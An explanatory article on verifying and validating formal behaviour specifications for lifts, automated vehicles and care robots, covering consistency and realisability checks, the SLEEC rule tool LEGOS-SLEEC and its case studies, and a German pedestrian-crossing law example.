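# Validating a formal behaviour specification against stakeholder needs

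## Needs, requirements, verification and validation

A formal behaviour specification is a set of logical statements about what a system must or may do under stated conditions. Engineers write such specifications for machines that act among people, particularly automated vehicles. A reasoner, a program that derives consequences from logical statements, can search a specification for contradictions. Because a specification can be free of contradictions and still prescribe the wrong behaviour, it must also be validated, which means checking whether the behaviour it prescribes is what passengers, other road users, lawmakers and regulators need.

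Engineers call the two jobs "verification" and "validation", but standards and textbooks disagree about which job each word refers to. The terms are easier to define using a machine simpler than a car, such as a passenger lift.

### From a need to a working lift

A lift has many stakeholders, including the people waiting on the landing, those already inside, the building's owner, the inspector and the maintenance firm. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, 2023), the international standard for the processes of a system's life from conception to disposal, defines a stakeholder as any person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in the system. Its examples include regulatory bodies and people the system affects negatively. According to a note in the standard, stakeholders' interests can oppose one another or the system itself.

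A stakeholder need is what someone affected by the system expects of it. Needs are often vague ("the lift should come soon") and often conflict. People inside the lift want the doors to shut promptly, while someone crossing the lobby with a walking frame wants them to stay open. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte et al., 2024) describes a similar conflict on the road. Passengers might expect an automated vehicle to stop for a pedestrian only when a collision is imminent, while the pedestrian might expect it to slow down early.

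A stakeholder requirement is a need that someone has interpreted, reconciled with other needs and worded so that an engineer can check it. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a requirement more loosely, as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions". The standard often uses the terms "stakeholder needs" and "stakeholder requirements" but, as Salem and colleagues point out, formally defines neither. They instead use a description from systems-engineering practice, which allows ambiguity in needs but not in requirements.

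Anderson's Edinburgh lecture slides, *A Framework for Testing and Analysis*, show how a statement that users can judge becomes one that engineers can test. Users can judge the sentence "if a user presses the button, an available lift must arrive soon", but engineers can't test it until "soon" is replaced with something measurable, such as "within 30 seconds". Anderson then asks the students whether this approach has problems. One problem is that no passenger asked for 30 seconds. Somebody picked the number, presumably based on an assumption about how long people will tolerate waiting. The word "available" hides another decision, since the sentence arguably requires nothing when every lift is busy.

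A formal axiom is a statement of the specification in a logic with exact meaning. The lift requirement might become:

∀f ∀t [ Call(f, t) → ∃t′ ( t ≤ t′ ≤ t + 30 ∧ Open(f, t′) ) ]

The formula means that for every floor f and every time t in seconds, if someone calls the lift to f at t, then the doors are open at f at some moment within the next 30 seconds. The formula is precise, but it already differs from the sentence above it. It omits "available" and replaces "arrive" with "doors open". It also sets no minimum time for the doors to stay open, so doors that open for half a second satisfy it.

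Different people carry out each of these steps, and each step is prone to its own errors. Stakeholders have the needs, and analysts write them down after conducting interviews or reading laws and guidelines. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, place the earliest gap at this step, between the change a stakeholder really wants and the written model of it. The typical error is omission. According to the textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, the team may overlook a needed behaviour because nobody considered the circumstances that require it.

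Systems and requirements engineers have to make assumptions and trade-offs when they turn the needs into requirements. They may strike the wrong balance between the people inside and the person with the walking frame, or write requirements that contradict each other. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* credits Michael Jackson with observing that specialists usually derive the requirements for different parts of a system separately, so that requirements on one part easily contradict those on another, and that engineers often miss these contradictions.

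People who know the logic translate the needs into axioms, ideally with a lawyer or other specialist. The risk is that the translation hides assumptions. Salem and colleagues criticise projects that translate the German road traffic regulation directly into logic for this reason. The legal text is deliberately vague, so the translator has to add qualitative and numerical assumptions, and the resulting formula includes them without showing where they came from.

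Programmers and manufacturers then build the system, and the familiar errors at this stage are bugs and misreadings. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a British case that came to light in 2018, in which women had not received their final invitation to routine breast-cancer screening. It was estimated at the time that this might have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 of them. The final report traced the incident to a mismatch between how the national service specifications expressed a woman's age and how the IT system defined it, though each definition may have looked sound on its own.

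### Two questions and three checks

Explanations of verification and validation usually start with two questions from the software engineer Barry Boehm. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes them from 1984 as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Checking that a lift arrives within the 30 seconds its requirements document allows is verification, while checking that its users can get into it is validation.

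The systems-engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 keeps the same division. Its 2023 edition lists verification and validation as separate processes, with the transition process between them. The wording of the 2015 edition, extracted in *Verification (glossary)* and *Validation (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, is close to Boehm's. Verification compares a system or one of its elements with the characteristics required of it. Validation means gaining confidence that the system can achieve its intended use and goals in the intended operational environment.

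These definitions are written for finished systems, but a specification exists long before the system is finished. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) gives definitions that suit a specification better. It defines verification as comparing two descriptions with each other, or checking one description for self-consistency, and validation as comparing a description with actual needs. The description may be a running program, a design or a specification, so engineers can validate a specification before there is anything to run. Pezzè and Young add that the comparison with needs always involves "human judgment and the potential for ambiguity, misunderstanding, and disagreement", whereas a good specification should leave no room for dispute about whether a given behaviour is acceptable.

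For a formal specification this yields three separate comparisons, which people often run together.

One form of verification is to check whether the axioms are consistent, meaning that they can all be true together. For example, a further axiom might keep the doors shut while a fire alarm sounds. If a scenario (a described situation and its development over time) has someone call the lift at the start of a ten-minute alarm, the reasoner will report that the axioms and the scenario cannot all be true together.

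An engineer can also verify the built lift against the axioms, by timing a thousand calls or by proving that the control program satisfies the formula. This is probably what most programmers mean by verification.

The remaining check, validation, compares the specification's axioms with the stakeholder needs. The lift whose doors open for half a second passes the other two checks, because the axiom about the 30 seconds contradicts nothing and the lift satisfies it. But the person with the walking frame never gets in, and only a comparison with that person's needs will expose the fault. A valid specification is therefore one whose prescribed behaviour complies with the stakeholder needs in the intended environment. In logic, "valid" instead describes a formula that is true under every interpretation. "If someone calls the lift, then someone calls the lift" is valid in this logical sense but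 useless as a specification.

### Other uses of the same words

The meanings of both words vary between industries. In civil aviation, the development guidance ARP4754 uses "validation" to mean determining that the requirements are correct and complete, which is close to the third comparison above. NASA's software handbook similarly describes requirements validation as a way to ensure that the requirements define the need completely, clearly, correctly and consistently. Because that list includes consistency, a NASA engineer could reasonably classify a check for contradictions as validation.

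By contrast, a note in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, reproduced in *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, describes validation as demonstrating that a safety-related system meets its safety requirements specification, which is verification by Boehm's questions. Bernardi and colleagues treat formal verification as a kind of validation, defining it as software validation by means of formal methods. A report that a specification "has passed validation" therefore means little unless the reader knows which things the engineers compared.

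Part of the trouble is that the word "requirements" is ambiguous. Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in the official electrotechnical vocabulary, defines validation as confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. This is Boehm's second question if "requirements" means what people need. But if it means the requirements document, a lift with half-second doors could pass validation because it meets the written requirements.

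Kannan and Salado try to resolve the confusion with a formal theory that treats verification and validation as ways of building knowledge. They use dynamic epistemic modal logic, which describes what an agent knows and believes, and how events such as tests change that knowledge and those beliefs. They distinguish the verification of needs, of requirements and of systems, and define a matching kind of validation for each.

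Their definition of verified needs is narrow. A set of needs counts as verified if and only if each need in it is well formed, that is, if it complies with the syntactic and semantic rules of the language in which the analyst expresses it. When that language is their own logic, a need must meet three conditions:

- it is an atomic proposition, so that it states one thing only;
- it is a well-formed formula of the language;
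- there is at least one possible world, in some logical model, in which it is true.

In effect, only the first condition can rule out a need, since an atomic proposition is well formed by definition and can always be true in some world. The test also checks each need separately, so "the doors close at once" and "the doors wait for latecomers" would both pass even though they conflict. Nor does it check whether anybody wants what the need describes, so "every passenger needs the doors to stay shut" counts as a verified need.

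The link to people comes in a separate definition, that of valid needs. Write N for the set of needs, G for the stakeholders' goals, and B for an agent's belief that everything in the set is satisfied. The needs are valid when two entailments hold:

B(N) ⊨ B(G) and ¬B(N) ⊨ ¬B(G)

The left-hand condition, sufficiency, means that anyone who believes the needs are met must also believe the goals are met. The right-hand condition, necessity, means that anyone who does not believe the needs are met cannot believe the goals are met. Necessity is a strong demand because a goal can be reached in more than one way. A person can also reach the fifth floor by escalator, for example. Kannan and Salado therefore define both conditions relative to an "implementation path", which is one chosen way of reaching the goals. Their definition of valid requirements has the same form, with requirements in place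 of needs and needs in place of goals.

According to Kannan and Salado's theorems, an inconsistent set of needs cannot be valid, and neither can an inconsistent set of requirements. Consistency is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient. Their Theorem 6 is less convincing. It holds that if the written needs contradict one another, any requirements are valid with respect to them, because a contradiction entails everything. But under their definition, requirements are valid only if they entail the needs, and a consistent set of requirements cannot entail a contradiction. The practical lesson they draw still holds without the theorem, namely that validating requirements against written needs is not enough if nobody has validated the written needs.

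### Specification insufficiencies and ISO 21448

*Verification and Validation (V&V)* complains at the end of its survey of definitions that engineers have no term for software that meets its requirements specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification does not cover. Road-vehicle safety now has a similar term, "specification insufficiency", which means a gap or error in the specification that can lead to hazardous behaviour even if the system does exactly what the specification prescribes. For example, the lift's half-second doors could injure someone even though no part of the lift has broken and no programmer has made a mistake in the code.

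ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from functional insufficiencies. These include insufficiencies in the specification of the intended functionality at the vehicle level, and insufficiencies of specification or performance in the electric and electronic elements that implement it. An automated vehicle specified to keep driving when it should stop is an example of the first kind, and a camera that does not work well enough in fog is an example of the second.

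ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, as well as hazards such as fire or electric shock unless the intended functionality itself causes them. It also excludes existing functions with well-established design and test methods, such as airbags and stability control. The standard is concerned throughout with unreasonable risk, so a car that stops too readily and makes its passengers miss their train fails a stakeholder need, but probably not one that the standard covers.

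Within that scope, developers must identify the insufficiencies that could lead to hazardous behaviour. Salem and colleagues take this to cover the behaviour specification, at least implicitly, because decisions and assumptions about behaviour are an obvious source of such insufficiencies. The standard also calls for traceability of specification and design, and for a set of vehicle-level requirements that supports design, verification and validation. It does not prescribe how to specify the behaviour, so a manufacturer may use prose, a structured language or logic.

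Related documents offer little guidance on this. IEEE 2846, as Salem and colleagues describe it, provides a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users move and leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers. The technical report ISO/TR 4804 acknowledges that some traffic rules, such as the meaning of a stop sign, apply directly in many contexts, while developers must interpret others. Salem and colleagues record the needs, the assumptions and the resulting manoeuvres in ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that a reasoner can process. They write that even then, proving consistency is not enough to claim that the specified behaviour is valid.

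## What a proof of consistency and other logical checks establish

An interpretation of a set of axioms fixes what the symbols refer to and which basic statements hold. If it makes every axiom true, logicians call it a logical model of the set. The set is consistent if it has at least one logical model, so a reasoner can prove consistency by finding just one, however odd the world it describes.

Three rules for an automated vehicle show how little this can amount to:

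1. Red → Stop (if the light ahead is red, the vehicle stops)
2. Emergency → Proceed (if an emergency vehicle is close behind, the vehicle proceeds)
3. ¬(Stop ∧ Proceed) (the vehicle never does both at once)

Each of the four basic statements can be true or false, which gives 16 combinations. Five of them satisfy all three rules:

| Red light | Emergency vehicle behind | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
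| no | no | stops |
| no | no | proceeds |
| no | no | neither (it reverses, say) |
| yes | no | stops |
| no | yes | proceeds |

Any one of these rows is enough to prove the rules consistent. The top three rows describe the same circumstances, yet the vehicle behaves differently in each, and the rules allow it to stop on an empty road for no reason. The engineers may have left that open on purpose or forgotten about it. The proof of consistency is the same either way, so it doesn't show that the specification is complete or unambiguous.

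A proof of consistency doesn't show that the specification is right either. If the engineers swap the two actions, so that the vehicle proceeds at red lights and stops in front of ambulances, the rules still have exactly five logical models and a reasoner will find them consistent. Rules for a pedestrian crossing can be wrong in less obvious ways and still be consistent.

### A red light and an ambulance

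Suppose an engineer enters a scenario in which the light is red and an ambulance is close behind. Rule 1 requires the vehicle to stop, rule 2 requires it to proceed, and rule 3 forbids the combination. No logical model satisfies all three rules in this scenario, so the reasoner reports an inconsistency.

In classical logic the damage spreads well beyond these rules, because a contradiction entails every statement whatsoever. The proof is short:

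- Rules 1 and 2 together give "the vehicle stops and proceeds".
- If that is true, so is "the vehicle stops and proceeds, or the speed limit in town is 300 km/h", since an "or" statement needs only one true part.
- Rule 3 makes the first part false, so the speed limit in town is 300 km/h.

The same steps prove that the speed limit is 10 km/h. An inconsistent specification is useless for guiding or verifying a vehicle, since it both requires and forbids every action. Paraconsistent logics block one of the steps, but the reasoners that engineers run on specifications generally use classical logic.

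Without the scenario, the three rules are consistent again. But no row of the table combines a red light with an emergency vehicle, so the rules entail ¬(Red ∧ Emergency), which means that no ambulance ever comes up behind a vehicle at a red light. This is a domain assumption, a statement about the environment that the specification relies on but cannot enforce, and nobody meant to make it.

An engineer who tests a red light in one scenario and an ambulance in another, but never both together, will find no inconsistency in either. The result of a consistency check therefore depends on which scenarios people entered, and "the specification is consistent" means little without a list of them.

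### The open-world assumption

Salem and colleagues write their behaviour specifications as ontologies. The standard ontology language, OWL, works under the open-world assumption, so a statement missing from the description counts as unknown. Most databases instead treat a missing statement as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. Travellers read a timetable this way when they conclude that no train runs at 3 a.m. because none is listed.

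The difference matters when a scenario is incomplete, as scenarios nearly always are. Suppose the engineer enters a red light but nothing about the traffic behind. A closed-world program concludes that there is no emergency vehicle because the engineer didn't enter one. An open-world reasoner leaves this open, and the check succeeds if any way of filling the gap satisfies the axioms. With the three rules above, the reasoner will even derive that no emergency vehicle is behind, without any information about the traffic there.

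In OWL, missing information doesn't cause a contradiction by itself. If an axiom requires every stopping vehicle to have a safe stopping place, and the scenario mentions none, the reasoner infers that an unnamed one exists, so the check doesn't expose the omission. OWL also allows two names to refer to one thing. If an axiom says that at most one vehicle is directly ahead, and the scenario has both a van and a lorry directly ahead, the reasoner infers that they are the same vehicle, unless someone has declared them different.

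Much of a reasoner's ability to detect errors comes from mundane declarations like Rule 3. Without Rule 3, the ambulance scenario is consistent even though the vehicle stops and proceeds at the same time.

### Realisability

A vehicle doesn't choose the colour of the light or the traffic behind it. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) draws the distinction that matters here: *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) explains that engineers can implement the specification of a closed system if it is satisfiable, but that of an open system, one that takes inputs from outside, only if it is realisable. A specification is realisable if some system satisfies it whatever the environment does. For a component that reacts once, with input x, output y and specification φ, the two conditions are:

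consistent: ∃x ∃y φ(x, y)

realisable: ∀x ∃y φ(x, y)

Over longer periods, realisability requires more than the second formula shows, because the system must choose each output without knowing future inputs.

Suppose a component receives a whole number and must return a whole number exactly half as large (adapted from an example in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, 2015). This requirement is consistent, since 2 gives 1, but not realisable, since no whole number is half of 3. The traffic rules fail in the same way, because the environment can supply a red light and an ambulance together. A realisability check finds this conflict even if nobody has thought of the scenario, which is a large advantage over a plain consistency check.

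*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) reports that the need for the stronger check became clear when students used formal requirements for components to prove three safety requirements for a whole system. Every group completed its proofs, but many succeeded only because they had specified the components incorrectly. Some had written requirements that contradicted each other for certain inputs. The paper concludes that consistency checking did not give a trustworthy answer, because it shows only that the requirements can be met in some environment, not in all of them.

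Professionals make such mistakes too. In the flight-control study, two requirements conflicted when two particular failure conditions occurred at the same time. Neither the engineers who drafted the requirements nor those who formalised them noticed the conflict. The analysis tool produced a counterexample, and the domain experts resolved the conflict by setting an order of precedence.

The traffic rules need a similar order of precedence, but a realisability check can't determine which order to choose. The rules are realisable whether the red light or the ambulance takes precedence, so the choice is a matter for traffic law and the people on the road.

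A false assumption about the environment can also make a specification realisable. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives the example of an arbiter, a component that shares a resource between two processes. It must answer every request with a grant, but may issue grants only while an external signal is on. If the environment keeps the signal off for ever, no arbiter can comply. The obvious repair is to assume that the signal comes on often enough, and *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* describes a way to compute such assumptions automatically, aiming for the least restrictive one. Someone still has to check whether the computed assumption is true of the environment. For example, an engineer could use the same method to repair the traffic rules with the false assumption that ambulances avoid red lights.

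Checking tools also have more specific limits. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of a robot that helps people dress, used realisability checks to find two conflicts, both caused by a requirement that triggers a confirmation whenever there is ambiguity or risk. But the checker ignores probabilities, so it treats a requirement to respond with 95% probability as a requirement to respond. The study also checked each category of requirements separately, so it presumably could have missed conflicts between categories.

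### SLEEC rules and the checks on them

SLEEC rules state social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms for machines that deal with people. Lawyers, ethicists and other non-programmers can write them in a small formal language close to English. A rule has the form "when trigger then response" and can include a deadline ("within 10 minutes"), a fallback ("otherwise") and exceptions, called defeaters ("unless"). A typical rule requires a care robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of the user asking, unless the user is underdressed.

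Even the word "unless" needs care. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) points out that earlier formalisations read it as an inclusive "or", which causes trouble once a rule has two exceptions. Suppose p means "the robot opens the curtains", q means "the user is undressed" and r means "the user is highly distressed". The formulas p ∨ q ∨ r and (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) look like the same rule, but they differ when the user is undressed and calm. In that case, the first allows the robot to leave the curtains shut, while the second requires it to open them.

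Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, present a method for checking SLEEC rules, N-Check, and a tool that implements it, LEGOS-SLEEC. The method treats a rule set as the collection of all histories it permits. A history is a sequence of moments, each with a time, the events that occur and the values of what the machine can measure, such as whether the user is underdressed. The tool translates the rules into first-order logic and searches for histories of a given kind. If L(Rules) stands for the permitted histories, four of the checks depend on whether that set overlaps with another:

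| Problem | The problem exists if |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict of rule r | L(Rules) contains no history that triggers r |
| Redundancy of rule r | L(Rules without r) contains no history that violates r |
| Over-restrictiveness for a purpose | L(Rules) contains no history that achieves the purpose |
| Insufficiency for a concern | L(Rules) contains a history in which the concern arises |

**Vacuity.** According to *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements* (2018), a vacuity check establishes whether satisfiable requirements are satisfiable "in a meaningful way". Suppose someone adds a second curtain rule, which forbids the robot from opening the curtains for 40 minutes after a request. The two rules are consistent, but both can be satisfied only if no properly dressed user ever asks. LEGOS-SLEEC reports this as a vacuous conflict. It doesn't report the traffic rules, because a red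 light can trigger rule 1 without conflict when no ambulance is there, and one such case is enough to pass the check.

**Conflict in a particular situation.** A situational conflict exists if events can lead, without any rule being broken, to a point where a rule triggers and no later events can satisfy all the rules. The ambulance at the red light is one example. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives another, in which an assistive robot must call the emergency services when the smoke alarm sounds, but must not call them for a person on the floor who hasn't agreed to it. The rules conflict if the alarm sounds while such a person is on the floor.

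Timing can hide these conflicts. In *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*, Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020) describe a system that must respond to each request after 3 to 4 time units and must stay silent for 3 units, starting 5 units after a repair signal. Neither rule causes a conflict alone. But if a repair signal arrives at time 0 and a request at time 3, the response is due at time 6 or 7, when the system must be silent. The conflict is unavoidable from time 3, though no rule is broken until later. Jéron and colleagues remove it by adding a rule that no request arrives during maintenance, which is again a statement about the environment.

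A check that finds no problems may still have missed some. LEGOS-SLEEC searches for situations in which one obligation directly blocks another, but its method doesn't cover a class of less direct, "transitive" conflicts. Checking large sets of rules also takes a lot of computation, so Jéron and colleagues start with small batches. They note that a subset can be consistent when the whole set isn't, and the reverse.

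A **redundancy** check finds rules that a specification could do without, but doesn't help find missing ones. For example, two further rules might require the robot to signal that it will open the curtains, unless the user is underdressed, and to open them within 20 minutes of signalling. The original 30-minute rule would then add nothing, though it would matter again if someone later changed the 20 minutes to 40. Redundant rules are often harmless, and some people keep them deliberately.

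A check for over-restrictiveness tests whether the rules make a stated purpose impossible. Suppose the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so the rules fail the check if the designers want it to stay with a fallen person for at least 30 minutes. Someone has to state that purpose before the check can be run. The check passes if the rules allow the purpose in even one possible sequence of events, so it can miss rules that let the robot do its job only in very unusual circumstances.

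**Insufficiency.** The curtain rule excuses the robot from opening the curtains when the user is underdressed, but doesn't forbid it to open them. If someone enters the concern "the curtains open while the user is underdressed", the tool will produce a history in which this happens even though the robot obeys the rule throughout.

The insufficiency check comes closest to validation because it compares the rules with something that people want to prevent. Mutation-based measures of specification strength can also be used to look for rules that permit too much, but they don't identify which of the permitted behaviours matter. The insufficiency check does, for the concerns on its list. People have to supply that list and word each concern in terms of events and measures already in the specification. The check will therefore miss the neighbours' concerns if nobody thinks to list them, and it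 can't take into account whether a window faces the street if the robot has no measure for that.

The order of the checks also matters. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso et al., 2024) recommends resolving conflicts first, because a conflict can hide a concern. If one rule requires a response to event A and another forbids that response, no permitted history contains A. Any concern that involves A then seems to be addressed, and any further rule about A seems redundant. This is a milder form of the principle that a contradiction entails everything.

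### The nine case studies

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, some still at the design stage and at least one already in use. The eight people who wrote and judged the rules were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. For each system, one or two technical participants worked with one to four non-technical ones. They wrote the rules, reviewed them by hand and agreed on them before meeting the tool's developers to go over the results. The tool took less than a minute per system.

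| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictive | Insufficiencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI (home-care robot) | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ASPEN (forest protection) | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoCar (priority for emergency vehicles) | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BSN (wearable health sensors) | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DressAssist (dressing robot) | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
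| CSI-Cobot (factory robot) | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| DAISY (hospital triage) | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DPA (data-processing agreements) | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SafeSCAD (driver attentiveness) | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |

The itemised results add up to 68 genuine issues, although the paper's abstract gives 62, and Kolyakov and colleagues later give 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules. The total is therefore unclear, but more than half of the genuine issues were insufficiencies, and every system had at least one. AutoCar, the system for making automated vehicles give priority to emergency vehicles, had nine insufficiencies in only 19 rules.

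The situational conflicts would have been hard to find by hand because each involved two or three rules and depended on the values of two or three measures out of 20 to 33. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the earlier manual review.

All six false alarms came from the insufficiency check. In each case the tool correctly found that the rules allowed the behaviour, but the participants decided that the rules didn't need to prevent it. They attributed the false alarms to concerns that were worded too generally. Some of these decisions took long discussion, including whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect their health sensors, which logic alone cannot settle.

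When participants fixed a genuine issue, about 60% of their changes added a rule and 23% refined one. They left one SafeSCAD issue unresolved because they considered it too complex. They also wanted suggestions for repairs. They would have liked to use the tool while writing the rules, and thought this would have saved at least ten hours of manual review.

These results are somewhat weakened because the participants co-wrote the paper, though they did not develop the tool, and because there was no control group. The study is decent evidence that the tool finds real faults in rules that careful people have already reviewed. It can't show how many faults remained, since nobody had an independent list.

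Kolyakov and colleagues report that the first version of the tool gave no help with typing errors, undefined events or wrong data types, so participants had to guess why their rules failed. Its diagnoses listed the value of every measure at every moment, though only a few of these values mattered. When the tool reported an insufficiency, participants had to search the whole rule set for a rule they could change.

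A revised version shows fewer values and points to related rules. Four people (a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor) each tried both versions on different systems. All four were faster with the new one, but this is weak evidence with so few people. On one conflict, the doctor was faster with the old version than the philosopher and the engineer were with the new one. The new diagnosis for insufficiencies helped when it pointed to three rules, but was little better than reading them all when it pointed to nine.

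### What the words mean

The nine case studies had a larger gap than the awkward diagnoses, because a reasoner treats the names of events as arbitrary symbols. In an example from Feng, Marsso and colleagues, a machine must both mute its notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low. A reader can see the conflict, but nothing in the logic connects "MuteNotifications" with "SendUserWarning", so the checks pass.

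GPT-4, a language model, suggested 103 relations between the terms in the nine rule sets, for instance that two events can't happen together or that "user" and "patient" mean the same person. The non-technical participants accepted 53 of them. With those relations added, LEGOS-SLEEC found 13 further issues, and the participants judged all of them genuine. Seven were redundancies and six were vacuous conflicts, five of which were in the hospital triage system.

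The earlier analysis had proved that there were no vacuous conflicts, and a second tool had confirmed this. The proof was sound, but it treated the words as symbols that could mean anything. Once people had written down some of what the words meant, rules that had seemed compatible turned out to be impossible to follow. Nearly half the suggested relations were wrong, so a team that accepted them without review would have been checking a different specification from the one it wrote.

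### Repairing a conflict

People who aren't programmers also struggle to understand what a checker reports. SLEECVAL, an older tool for SLEEC rules, describes a conflict as a sequence of events and clock ticks. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, added a language model that explains the sequence in plain English and suggests two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to fix rule sets with four planted errors. Both groups fixed two of the errors without the explanations and all four with them, and one group finished in half the time when it had the explanations. Some of the suggested repairs had syntax errors.

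The study counted an error as fixed when the checker stopped reporting it. This is a reasonable measure of debugging, but deleting either of the two rules would also count as a fix, even if people needed the deleted rule more.

A case in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of repair matters. An extension of LEGOS-SLEEC found a situational conflict in the rules for a network of wearable health sensors. If a patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking their vital signs outdoors, one rule requires the tracking to stop and another requires it to continue.

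Two requirements engineers negotiated a solution with the system's engineer, who explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They agreed that the system would anonymise the data and transmit them differently, and they removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent. No patient took part, so nobody there could say whether a patient who had asked for less monitoring would be content with anonymous monitoring.

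## A consistent specification that fails: the pedestrian crossing example

A tool could find the fault in the wearable sensor rules because they conflicted in one situation. Salem and colleagues wrote rules for an automated car approaching a zebra crossing. A reasoner confirmed that these rules were consistent, but in one of their two scenarios, a car that follows them hits a pedestrian.

Both scenarios are hypothetical. They illustrate the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, a method for turning laws and other sources of stakeholder needs into axioms while documenting the assumptions involved.

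### The steps of the analysis

The method distinguishes norm behaviour from target behaviour. Norm behaviour is what people expect of road users in general, such as "drivers let pedestrians cross at zebra crossings". It arises from legal, societal and ethical needs, and its demands may conflict. Target behaviour is what a road user should do in a particular scenario, such as "this car stops before this crossing", after someone has interpreted the norm behaviour and resolved any conflicts in it. Norm behaviour therefore belongs with the stakeholder needs, and target behaviour with the stakeholder requirements.

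Conflicts are left unresolved until a scenario is available to resolve them in. This seems sensible, because passengers who want to keep moving and pedestrians who want to cross conflict only in particular places. An engineer who resolves the conflict in one of those places can write down the conditions the decision depends on.

The work then proceeds as follows:

1. The team chooses its knowledge sources, which are the documents that express stakeholder needs, such as laws and ethical guidelines. It analyses what they require, often with the help of court decisions and legal commentaries.
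2. Engineers model the road and the required behaviour in two ontologies.
3. They write if-then rules that lead from the things on the road to the manoeuvres the car may perform.
4. A reasoner checks whether the ontologies and rules are consistent. If it finds an error, the team goes back to the rules, the ontologies or the analysis of the sources, depending on where the error arose.
5. Experts judge whether the specified behaviour complies with the needs, and whether the chosen sources cover those needs well enough in the first place.

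The team ends up with a formal specification and a written explanation of why the specified behaviour meets stakeholder needs. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), on the safety of automated driving, makes the related argument that developers must capture laws, standards and societal expectations in a structured way to trace safety claims back to them.

The fourth step cannot replace the fifth. Salem and colleagues accept this, but they overstate what a proof of consistency establishes when they write that it shows the specification to be unambiguous, since the traffic-light rules were consistent but ambiguous.

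The first of the two ontologies describes the road, including lanes, markings, signs and road users. The second describes behaviour and contains the car's mission (here, to follow the road), the knowledge sources, the available manoeuvres, and "facts" such as "there is a valid pedestrian crossing". Each manoeuvre combines an action along the lane (start, stop, follow the desired speed or follow another vehicle) with a sideways one (keep the lane, change lane or pass). Engineers can link a manoeuvre to the law behind it, so anyone who questions the manoeuvre can look up its source.

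A grid of zones, three columns by four rows, connects the two ontologies. The car is in the middle column of the third row, and the crossing is two zones ahead of it. The zones have no lengths in metres, so "near" and "far" depend only on which zone something is in.

### Section 26 in four parts

The example's knowledge sources are section 26 of the German road traffic regulation, which deals with pedestrian crossings, and the accompanying administrative guideline. Manufacturers have good reason to start with the law, since type approval in the European Union depends on whether a vehicle's behaviour complies with local traffic rules. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) adds that German law requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to be able to comply with traffic rules by themselves. Taken literally, this could mean that a system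 loses its permit the first time it breaks a rule.

Section 26, in the official text from Germany's federal ministry of justice (Bundesministerium der Justiz), requires vehicles other than rail vehicles to let people on foot or in wheelchairs cross if those people recognisably want to use the crossing. Vehicles may then approach only at moderate speed, and must wait if necessary. The January 2026 text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz has the same wording.

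German lawyers typically assess a case in four parts, and Salem and colleagues treat each scenario as a case. They analyse both scenarios together.

The **premise** states the question in neutral terms. The question is usually yes-or-no, but here the team wanted to discover the relevant facts and rules, so it used an open question and asked which duties section 26 imposes on the driver in these two scenarios.

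In the **definition**, the lawyer sets out the relevant norms and the conditions under which they apply. Drivers must give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a pedestrian crossing. Lines on the road (sign 293 in the regulation) mark the crossing, and a blue sign (sign 350) also indicates it.

The **subsumption** applies the norms to the case. Its core is a syllogism in which a norm attaches a consequence to a condition, the condition holds in this case, and the consequence therefore holds too. Both scenarios contain the lines, the blue sign, and a car and a pedestrian near the crossing. The team assumes that the pedestrian's position signals an intention to cross and concludes that the car must stop.

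The answer to the opening question is that the driver must enable the pedestrian to cross in both scenarios, which means driving at moderate speed and stopping if necessary.

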